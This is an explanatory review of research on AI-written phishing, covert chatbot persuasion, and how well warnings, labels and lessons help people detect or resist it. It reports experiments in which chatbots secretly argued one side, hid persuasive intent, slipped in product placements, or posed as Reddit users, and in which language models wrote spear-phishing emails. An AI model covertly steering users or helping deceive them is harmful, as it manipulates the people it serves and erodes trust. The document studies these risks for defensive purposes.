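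The DeepMind researchers also didn't ask participants whether they had noticed any steering. The closest question asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". The manipulative version averaged 3.50 in the policy experiments and 3.47 in finance, while the other version averaged 3.70 and 3.56. All four averages are above the midpoint of 3, although both versions were secretly arguing for one side. The health chatbot scored only 2.64 for the manipulative version and 2.48 for the other, but people may have marked it down because they disliked it generally.

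Research on persuasion often leaves out questions about detection. Noels and colleagues, for instance, excluded from their survey any study that measured only whether people could detect AI-written text. A developer could fill the gap cheaply by giving a random half of participants a time limit, then asking everyone whether the chatbot had been trying to push them towards an answer. Salvi and colleagues asked their book buyers this question. It would have to come last, after participants had committed their money, because it could make them suspicious.

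## Do laboratory findings on detection hold for phishing and fraud?

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a link or handing over data. Many employers send harmless imitations to their own staff and count who clicks, and these tests provide the best record of how people respond to deception outside the laboratory. Unlike most laboratory participants, employees reading email haven't been asked to look for lies, and few of the messages they receive are deceptive. Employees are also trying to get work done, and a wrong click may cost somebody money.

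Field trials only partly reproduce the conditions of real phishing and fraud. Researchers often have to tell recipients something in advance, and recipients don't lose money by clicking on a simulated phishing message.

Click rates also don't measure detection, because someone who doesn't click may have recognised the email as phishing, found it boring or never opened it. A trial that sends only phishing emails has no false-alarm rate, so it can't measure sensitivity (d′).

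### AI-written phishing in real inboxes

The best-known trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), tested only 101 people, recruited mainly around universities. Of those who received a generic phishing email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for personalised emails written by AI, 54% for emails written by human experts, and 56% for emails written by AI with human help.

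Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54% figures have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to attribute to chance, but it reflects personalisation as well as AI authorship. The participants had also signed up for a study and expected targeted marketing emails, so a stranger writing about their work would have seemed less odd than usual. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal version of the study, reports the same click rates. Although it is dated 2026, its emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it provides little evidence about current AI.

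In 2025, Heiding and journalists tested phishing emails written by AI chatbots on 108 older Americans, all unpaid volunteers. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, about 11% (around 12 people) clicked. Five of the nine emails drew clicks: two by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. Nobody clicked on the emails by ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but a dozen clicks are far too few to rank the chatbots. The reported results include no human-written emails for comparison.

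A much larger trial followed in 2026. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to 7,741 addresses at a university as part of its security training:

| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, written by a human expert | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
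| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row, which is the share of emails sent rather than delivered.)

These recipients had more warning than most people get. A week before the first phishing email, the university sent them training materials and told them to delete anything suspicious.

Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of AI personalisation when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most of those who got a generic one had none. More of the generic emails also failed to arrive, which suggests that some of those addresses were no longer in use. About 600 people with public information got a generic email, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the email and how much information there was. These rates average about 6%,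 so personalisation seems to have slightly less than doubled the click rate among similar people.

The human expert did better than the AI, even allowing for a margin of error of about eight points. Hackenburg and colleagues found the opposite in political conversations, where AI was more persuasive than elite debaters. However, Czybik and colleagues used small open models, while Hackenburg and colleagues used some of the most capable ones available. An AI also can't answer objections or pile up facts in a single email, and doing so seemed to account for much of its advantage in conversation.

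Other large trials tested AI-written emails that were not personalised. Czybik and colleagues describe a trial by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 recipients, in which click rates passed 30%, particularly at smaller companies. In another trial, with 9,129 recipients at a university, AI-written emails were about as effective as human-written ones.

Fraud often takes more than one message. In a "pig-butchering" scam, the fraudster builds a relationship with the victim before asking for an investment. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) reports on a simulation in which participants trusted a chatbot more than a human scammer and were more likely to do what it asked. That fits the results on conversation better than the university trial does, though participants in a simulated scam don't risk their savings.

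### The email matters more than the training

Click rates seem to vary widely with the content of the phishing email, so we should not expect estimates of how easily AI fools people, such as 10%, 11% and 54%, to agree. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, which sent ten simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. The share of recipients who clicked was 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password, 27.7% for one about the dress code and 30.8% for one about holiday policy, with the other emails falling within that range.

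The hospital had randomly assigned its employees to five groups. Four groups saw training material whenever they clicked on a phishing link, and the fifth saw only an error page. The trained groups clicked on about 12% of phishing emails and the fifth group on about 14%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points.

Even that small improvement may reflect extra suspicion rather than skill, because the hospital didn't measure how many genuine emails employees ignored.

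The clicks are also hard to blame on a few careless people, since 56% of employees clicked at least once in the eight months. On average, 12.7% of recipients clicked on each email. If they had been a new random selection each time, about two-thirds of employees would have clicked at least once. The actual figure is lower, so some people were more prone to clicking than others, but the difference was too small for an employer to solve the problem by identifying them.

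### Why training looks better in the laboratory

Earlier experiments had found that training works well, but Ho and colleagues point out that most of them used volunteers, who often spent several minutes on the material (15 minutes in one case). Hospital employees were shown the training during a working day, just after they had clicked on a link. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Laboratory experiments can show what people learn when they pay attention to training, but most of the hospital's employees did not pay attention to it.

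Engaging with training might help. Employees who completed an interactive session, answering questions about an example email, had 19% lower odds of clicking on later phishing emails than others given the same kind of training. Completing a static page of advice brought no such benefit, and employees who completed several static sessions did worse. Ho and colleagues take the contrast as a hint that interactive training teaches something. But interactive training also takes more patience to finish, so those who finished may already have been more careful. The poor results for static training may also reflect who completed it, because only people who clicked repeatedly could complete several sessions.

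In an earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training after a failed test didn't make them more resistant and may have made them more likely to click. In a follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training slightly reduced later clicks, but Ho and colleagues note that it worked no better than an email warning employees about the consequences of failing again. Perhaps training helps mainly by reminding people that phishing exists, which is the kind of trigger for suspicion that truth-default theory describes.

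*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a far larger effect, a 52% fall in susceptibility at one organisation within six to eight months of simulated emails and immediate feedback. If the hospital had sent its holiday email in January and its password email in August, the change of email alone would have cut clicks by 94%. A fall over time is therefore convincing only if an untrained group receives the same emails and doesn't improve as much.

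### What people say they would click

Asking people how they would respond to a phishing message is cheaper and safer than sending them one. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) surveyed people in this way, and participants knew they were judging simulated phishing emails. The researchers say they did not design the survey to estimate how often such emails would succeed.

An experiment that received a lot of press coverage in August and September 2026 has the same limitation. The original paper is Francia, Taylor and colleagues' *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot study at Brigham Young University. Each of 25 participants received 12 text messages printed on cards, all personalised from details they had provided. GPT-4 wrote six, and students wrote the other six in 2023. Participants sorted the cards from most to least likely to make them click, then marked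 where in the row they would stop clicking.

They put 28% of the AI's messages and 21.3% of the students' above the mark. The email security company Paubox reports that the margin of error for the difference runs from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in the AI's, so the experiment doesn't show which was more convincing. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* nevertheless says that the AI matched or beat humans "in 80% of cases". In the preprint, 80% is the probability, under one statistical model, that the AI's messages were better by any amount.

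Participants correctly guessed who had written a message 52% of the time, much like the readers in other studies of AI text. According to Paubox, they missed clues. Emojis appeared in 66% of the AI's messages and 2% of the students', but only five participants mentioned them, and three of those five thought they were a sign of a human writer.

We can't tell from the 28% figure how many people would have clicked on a real phone. The cards had no working links and showed no sender's number. Sorting them made participants read every message, including ones they would normally have ignored, which might make the stated rate too high. It might equally be too low, because participants had time to compare the messages without distraction, and few people like to admit they would fall for a scam. The university trial's 10.4% doesn't show which, because the messages and the people were different. To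 find out, researchers would have to send the same messages to one random group and show them on cards to another.

Ratings of suspicion have a similar weakness, although they can include genuine messages. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated real phishing emails 1.61 points more suspicious than genuine emails. Another group rated AI-written phishing 0.36 points less suspicious than genuine emails. Readers like the second group would do worse than chance if they deleted the emails that looked most suspicious. But at work, they could also consider whether they were expecting the email, or check with the supposed sender.

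### Urgency and workload

Security advice often treats urgency as a warning sign, and people seem to have heard it. Eight of the 25 participants in the card-sorting experiment mentioned urgent or frightening wording. Six said it made them less likely to click, and one explained that scammers are "trying to get you to shut off your logical brain". The other two said they would click quickly to fix the problem. But they were all predicting their behavior in a calm setting, and some of the six might act differently if a message threatened to lock them out of an account just before a deadline.

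The field trials suggest phishing doesn't need to be urgent to work. At the hospital, the two emails about account and password problems, which scammers usually present as urgent, fooled fewer than 2% of recipients. Employees were far more likely to click on news about holidays and dress codes. In the 2026 university trial, people who received the AI's personalised emails reported feeling little pressure to click, though only 19 people completed the survey. Neither trial tested the same email with and without urgent wording, so the differences may come from the topics. Employees may have seen too many fake password warnings to fall for them.

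Urgent wording is also different from a real lack of time. Jones and colleagues (2019) found that people made more mistakes in judging emails when asked to answer faster, which agrees with the experiments on news headlines. But their participants knew they were supposed to be judging emails.

None of the field trials described here randomly varied how busy recipients were, so the size of any effect of time pressure at work is unknown. As a rough comparison, Sultan and colleagues' six-second deadline lowered accuracy on headlines by about three percentage points. If time pressure had an equally large effect on email, the harm would be greater than the benefit of the hospital's training, but only about a tenth of the difference between the hospital's most and least effective phishing emails.

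The harm could be greater than that, because participants in an experiment are already trying to judge the message and a deadline just gives them less time, while a busy employee may never ask whether an email is genuine. New employees offer some indirect evidence that circumstances matter. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, they made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but about 25% of those who fell for phishing, so they were at least three times as likely to be fooled as their colleagues. They may have been overloaded, but they also didn't yet know what a normal email from their employer looked like.

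A heavy workload could also reduce clicks, since people who are behind on their email don't open all of it. During holiday periods in the same organisation, employees left many of the simulated emails unanswered or didn't get to them until they came back. A trial of workload would therefore need to record which emails people opened and count clicks only among those.

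## Does AI persuasion measured in experiments appear in ordinary use?

Most persuasion experiments pay people to talk to a chatbot about an issue the researchers chose. Ordinary users open a chatbot for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet or planning a meal, and politics usually comes up only when they raise it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested both situations in one field experiment with 3,160 people.

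Participants used a chatbot for eight weeks. Kalla randomly gave some of them a version that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group did too, but then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

| What participants experienced | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
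|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks with the covert chatbot | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how much people's attitudes vary. If attitudes on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, the covert chatbot would have moved people by 1 point and the open conversation by 11. The 11-point shift is close to the effect of conversations with AI in the large British experiments.

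The covert effect is too small to measure precisely with this many people. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations either way, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusted for people's initial attitudes. The true effect could then be zero or as much as a third of the open conversation's effect.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Kalla still concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

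### Why did the covert chatbot change so little?

The open conversation shows that people in this sample could still change their minds about this policy after eight weeks with a chatbot, so stubborn participants or an unusually settled issue can't explain the weak covert effect. Several other explanations remain possible.

Many participants may have raised the policy only once or twice, or never. The covert arguments may also have been weaker, since a chatbot that has to answer a user's question can't spend ten minutes presenting evidence on another subject. Users may have given little attention to an argument included with an answer they needed. The effect of a remark in the first week also had nearly two months to fade, whereas the open conversation came at the end.

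We can't tell these explanations apart by comparing Kalla's three groups, because the covert chatbot and the open conversation could have differed in all of these ways at once. Other experiments help a little in distinguishing them.

Openness probably didn't make the open conversation more persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and belief still fell by 9.1 points among those who were told. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment, found that disclosing the intent to persuade made a chatbot less persuasive, so secrecy should, if anything, have helped Kalla's covert chatbot.

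But secrecy also limits what a chatbot can say. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, the chatbot that had to hide its purpose kept about 40% of the openly persuasive version's advantage over a neutral one. Kalla's covert chatbot had only about 9% of the effect of the open conversation. Books and economic policy are very different, but the comparison suggests that toned-down arguments explain only part of the gap. Salvi's shoppers all had to choose a book, so the subject always came up.

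Brevity may weaken AI persuasion less than one might expect. In *Just the Facts*, a concise AI used 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 with no detectable loss of persuasion, while an AI that couldn't use facts was much less persuasive. A covert chatbot might therefore persuade people with fewer words if it could still include evidence, though a sentence or two in an answer about something else is far less than 588 words.

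Divided attention could make a message more or less persuasive. In a 1976 experiment by Petty, Wells and Brock, distraction made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more so. Good evidence, which recent models are best at providing, should therefore persuade a half-attentive user less than an attentive one.

It would be useful to compare people who raised the policy with the covert chatbot to people who raised it with the unmodified one. The comparison would be fair if the two chatbots behaved alike until the topic first came up. To measure how much the persuasion fades, another group could have the open conversation in the first week and report their attitudes in the eighth.

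### How a small average can include a large effect

The average covers everyone in the group, including people who never mentioned the policy. Roughly:

average effect = share of people who met the arguments × initial effect on each of them × share of that effect that remained

Kalla's average of 0.034 is compatible with very different values on the right-hand side. The table uses invented exposure rates, and its last column assumes that 40% of the effect remained, close to the share Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o a month after a conversation.

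| Share who met the arguments | Initial effect if nothing faded | Initial effect if 40% remained |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.85 |

If a quarter of participants encountered the arguments and 40% of the effect remained, the covert chatbot was initially almost as persuasive per person reached as the open conversation, but if every participant encountered them, it was only weakly persuasive.

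The average matters more for an election than the effect per person, so Kalla's conclusion doesn't depend on which row is right. But it may not hold in other circumstances. If the topic rarely came up, the effect could grow during a campaign, when more people ask about politics. It could also grow if a chatbot raised the policy unprompted, though users might then notice more easily what it was doing.

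The average is less reassuring for people who discuss economic policy with a chatbot every evening. They might be as easy to influence as participants in a laboratory experiment, and they would have far more conversations with it.

### From opinions to actions

Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one in 10 participants in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, switched their voting intention after talking to the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' election experiments. David Rand, one of the researchers, cautioned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

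*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions directly in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade people to sign a real petition on a subject such as electoral reform, child poverty or facial recognition. To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A comparison group talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

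The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation about 8 pence more from their study bonus. The researchers had told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, so persuasion can have a large effect even when its purpose is hidden, if the whole conversation is about the subject. Kalla's small result is therefore less likely to be due to secrecy and more likely to be due to low exposure or attention.

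The ways of arguing that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies:

- Information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points.
- Helping people plan when and how to act raised signatures by 21.2 points.
- Leading people through a series of small commitments raised them by 20.6 points.
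- Letting the model choose freely among all the methods raised them by 23.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. They warn that studies of attitudes alone may misrepresent AI's influence on behaviour.

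The warning is reasonable, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. With 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is even wider. All eight strategies also raised signatures by similar amounts, so there was little variation to explain. Correlations between strategies also don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed. The poor performance of the information strategy is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the strategies at random.

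The people whose opinions the AI changed were often different from the people it prompted to sign the petition. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't previously supported it, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

Kalla's covert chatbot always argued against what people already thought, so his experiment provides little evidence about whether chatbots can mobilise people to act on views they already hold. A chatbot used that way might have a larger effect on behaviour. It would also be harder to notice, because people have little reason to suspect a chatbot that agrees with them.

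Signing a petition is a small commitment, and the researchers say that behaviour that demands more of people may be harder to change. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested a decision with more money at stake. About a quarter of its 572 participants acted as advisers. The rest entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. It found no effect on the amount they chose to give from a discussion with either ChatGPT-5.5 or a human adviser. But this AI was there to give advice, and with about 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

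### Is attention harder to get than agreement?

Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026).

A campaign's total effect is the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average effect on each. In the 2026 experiments on political persuasion, AI moved people about 13 points, while ordinary online workers moved them 4.7. Replacing an untrained human with one of the best models therefore multiplied the effect by less than three, whereas reach can vary by a factor of hundreds. In the petition paper, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to changing behaviour with AI may be exposure or engagement. They cite a preprint by their co-author Ben Tappin, *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than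 persuasiveness*.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of persuasion by accounting for both whether people receive a message and whether they then accept it. According to Simon, the paper estimates that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to a campaign but not transformative.

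Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, of which about 400 (1.7%) led to conversations. If one in 25 of those people switched their voting intention, as in the American experiment, the campaign would have gained about 16 supporters. Vector Political, a firm that trains such chatbots, counted more than 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts. At the same rate, about 1,400 people would have switched, presumably spread over many contests.

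The people who reply aren't a random sample, so these estimates could be too high or too low. Committed supporters may be the most eager to talk, and they are already persuaded. On the other hand, Vector says that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, much longer than in most experiments, though they may leave long gaps between texts. Sending another million texts also requires far fewer staff than knocking on another million doors.

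Persuasive messages reach people more easily when they want to hear arguments. For about four months, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which the original posters give to comments that change or seriously challenge their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments, from unpaid people who hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. This is good evidence that AI can persuade people outside the laboratory, but not that it can persuade people who aren't looking for arguments.

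Advertisers also have an easier job than political persuaders, because products are relevant to many everyday requests. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (The Media Online, 2026), written by the researchers who built the chatbot with product placements, explains that the chatbot could answer a request for a diet and exercise plan by recommending a particular calorie-tracking app. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention and needs only a suitable question. Kalla's result on one economic policy is therefore not a reason to worry less about chatbots influencing what people buy.

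Simon and the petition researchers, Hackenburg and colleagues, disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues think a conversation of under ten minutes could meaningfully influence political behaviour if people can be drawn into one, which they acknowledge may be difficult outside a paid survey. Simon expects obstacles such as getting people's attention to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. They differ mostly on how long attention will stay hard to get as more people use chatbots for more of their lives.

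### Would anyone notice if AI were changing minds?

Tadepalli (2026) goes further than Simon in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see it working, and that there is no evidence that we do. He concludes that persuasion in experiments does not carry over to the real world.

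The midterm elections seem to support him. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, spending on AI-generated political ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million. Republicans sponsored most of the ads, but Democrats won convincingly. Many of the ads showed scenes too absurd to believe. Covert foreign campaigns also had trouble finding an audience. Three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles.

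An election result can't show what effect the advertisements had, because nobody knows how the same election would have gone without them. The Republicans might have lost by more. Also, most of this material was videos or social media posts, which can't respond to a voter's objections as a chatbot can.

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 false or misleading items that the British charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. People had seen them tens of millions of times in total. The researchers judged that 46 items (41%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to harm, such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. The other 66 had little or no such potential, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim, so reaching an audience was not always enough to make harm likely.

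These percentages describe cases that fact-checkers chose to investigate, which aren't a representative sample of what people see. They also measure potential rather than actual harm. AI's role was often uncertain. Fact-checkers were unequivocal about it in 33 cases and almost certain in another 13.

Failing to find an effect is stronger evidence against it when a real effect would have been easy to detect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is changing many people's political views. If observers would detect such an effect 80% of the time, and never report one that isn't there, finding nothing should lower that estimate to 17%. If they would detect it only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 47%.

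Researchers can watch for bot networks and television advertisements, but outside researchers and journalists usually can't read private chats. The companies involved may keep records of these chats, and CBS News reports that campaigns can receive full transcripts of voters' text conversations, so Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) exaggerates when it argues that nobody monitors or audits them. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher quoted by CNA, calls researchers' reliance on social media companies for data "problematic" and says it is too early to tell whether the safeguards for the midterms worked.

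Opinion polls wouldn't reveal much either. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would easily miss the 1-point shift that Kalla measured. If 2% of voters replied to a campaign's chatbot and their views shifted by 21 points, the overall result would move by less than half a point, which the poll would also miss.

Tadepalli is right that nobody has shown AI changing minds on a large scale, but the lack of visible cases is weak evidence about private conversations. Kalla's experiment is much better evidence, because he controlled the chatbot and didn't have to search for covert persuasion. But it covered only one policy over eight weeks, and the chatbot waited for users to raise the subject.

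## What helps people detect or resist, and does it still work in a hurry?

Outsiders can rarely see private conversations with chatbots, so users have to do much of the protecting themselves. Researchers have tried to help them with warnings, labels, lessons, simple rules, practice and automated detectors. The experiments rarely varied how much time people had, so we mostly have to judge whether an aid would help somebody in a hurry by how much reading and thinking it requires.

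### Warnings before a conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a four-sentence warning on Americans about to talk to a chatbot. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate, can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", and may present only one side of an issue. The chatbot then tried to change their political views. In the first experiment, 1,992 people talked with GPT-4.1 about housing. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage.

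Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, give or take about 11 percentage points, or by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People who got no warning moved 8.4 points on average, so a 2-point reduction is only about a quarter of that rather than 48%, presumably because the averages weight the topics differently.

The true reduction in persuasion could also be larger than 48%. The chatbot usually argued against participants' first answers, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one next time anyway. This drift probably accounts for some of the 8.4 points, and a warning can't prevent it.

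A third group in the second experiment also learned which side the AI had been instructed to argue for. This fuller warning reduced the change by 3.5 points and the general warning reduced it by 3.2, with no detectable difference between the two.

Orchinik and Rand drew on two older ideas. The first is forewarning, which Petty and Cacioppo studied in 1977. People who know that a persuasive message is coming can think of objections before it arrives. The second is persuasion knowledge, which Friestad and Wright described in 1994. People learn over the years how sellers and campaigners work, and become more guarded when they recognise an attempt to persuade them.

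Preparing objections takes time, but people can quickly decide to trust a source less. If participants had been preparing objections, knowing which side the AI would take should have helped them. It gave no extra benefit, which fits better with participants trusting the AI less, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that they prepared objections. If people simply became more guarded, the warning might still work in a hurry, provided they read it. Reading it takes about 14 seconds at 240 words a minute, and more than half of the training sessions in the hospital phishing trial ended within ten seconds.

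The experiments didn't compare the warning's effect on true and false claims, so it is unclear whether it made people more discerning or just more suspicious, even of accurate information. Orchinik and Rand found that general trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. But someone can trust AI as much as before and still dismiss a sound argument in one conversation. In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, Hameleers and van der Meer raise the same concern about misinformation warnings, which may also make accurate news less credible.

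Other warnings have had less effect. In the bookshop experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels only slightly reduced how often people chose sponsored books, and disclosing the AI's aim made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

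### Labels on AI-written messages

Labels on AI-generated messages are meant to make readers think more critically about them, and the EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest got no information about the author.

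The messages increased support by 9.7 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of just under two points. Messages with the human label increased support by about one point more than those with the AI label, which could be chance. About 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, so they hadn't ignored it.

This was a favourable test for AI-written messages, because the researchers had labelled the model an expert and corrected any factual errors. A plain "AI-generated" label on a dubious post might have more effect.

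Some earlier studies did find that labels matter. Noels and colleagues describe one in which people found arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. But most proposed laws would label AI content and leave human content unlabelled, so comparing an AI label with no label is more relevant. In another study they describe, people rated an adviser as less competent after learning it was an AI but were just as willing to use the advice.

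A label takes only a moment to read, but a hurried reader may miss it, as many people missed the "Sponsored" link in the chatbot advertising experiment. Missing the label wouldn't matter much, though, if it makes little difference even to people who read and believe it.

### Tips for spotting fakes

A warning can make people more guarded, but it doesn't show them what to look for. In *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, Huang and Hu (2025) gave Americans a warning, tips on spotting deepfakes, or both. The tips improved detection and made people more confident in their ability.

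Tudor (2026) reports in *Can AI and Media Literacy Guidance Improve AI-Generated Content Detection?* that neither the warning alone nor the warning combined with the tips had the same effect as the tips alone. The result for the combination is odd because those participants also got the tips. The warning may have distracted them from the tips, or made them more suspicious of real material.

In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, detailed advice on AI-made images helped people tell true headlines from false ones more than general advice did. Both kinds of advice also lowered belief in real headlines. Tudor adds that specific tips, such as checking for unnatural hands, led people to spend longer examining the content. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra time, which people wouldn't have under a deadline.

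*Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes* describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans got one of five kinds of lesson or none. Written and visual lessons helped people tell real images from deepfakes straight away, but the benefit was smaller two weeks later. None of the lessons significantly reduced trust in real images.

Looking for a malformed hand takes seconds, but other checks are much slower. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) notes that reverse image search takes time and effort and has to be repeated for every suspicious picture. Quick visual checks stop working when the fakes improve. *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos* (Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta, 2025) found that 1,361 people in Switzerland struggled to identify high-quality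 deepfakes by their visual features in ten-second clips.

Lessons about text can't teach people to look for visual flaws such as misshapen hands. *Cognitive load emotional asymmetry and the third person effect* (2026) compared three lessons on health misinformation: how AI works, how to check facts, and how to guard against emotional influence. The lessons improved detection, and the one on emotion worked best. It may also suit hurried readers better than the lesson on fact-checking, since noticing that a message is alarming takes less time than looking up its claims.

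### Judging one thing only

Hurried readers might do better with a single rule than with a list of tips. In *Rhyme or reason*, Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin argue that current lessons are often complex and time-consuming, and they designed one to be easy to remember and carry out.

The strongest evidence for a simple rule comes from research on lies. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, told people to judge a statement only by how detailed it was. Honest people can describe what they remember, while liars have to invent details and risk getting caught. Most other signs of lying are weak, and people find it hard to combine several into one verdict.

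| Experiment | Judging only detail | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Written alibis | 65–67% correct | 50–52%, using any clues |
| Live interviews | 79% | – |
| First comparison with several cues | 59% | 54%, using four cues |
| Second comparison with several cues | 66% | 59%, using several cues |

In the live interviews, four interviewers rated detail from 0 to 10 and accepted as true any statement that scored six or more. They correctly classified 91% of the honest statements and 67% of the lies, which gives a d′ of about 1.8, compared with the usual 0.24. This figure is imprecise because they interviewed only 44 people.

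The rule depends on choosing the right cue. People who judged only whether speakers looked away could barely tell lies from truths.

Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparisons between one cue and several with 549 people. They confirmed the second result but not the first. In the first comparison, people who judged only detail were right 62.4% of the time, and those who used four cues were right 64.2% of the time. Zickfeld and Elbæk explain that people in the second comparison also had an explicit rule for turning their rating into a verdict. That rule may account for much of the benefit.

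A fixed cut-off should also help in a hurry, because people make only one rating and don't have to weigh it against anything else. *Judging fast and slow* describes a theory that people rely more on simple cues when they lack time or mental capacity. But in its experiments, time pressure did not strengthen the tendency to believe repeated statements, so haste doesn't reinforce every shortcut. People in a hurry might also return to a familiar but useless cue, such as eye contact, instead of one they have just learned.

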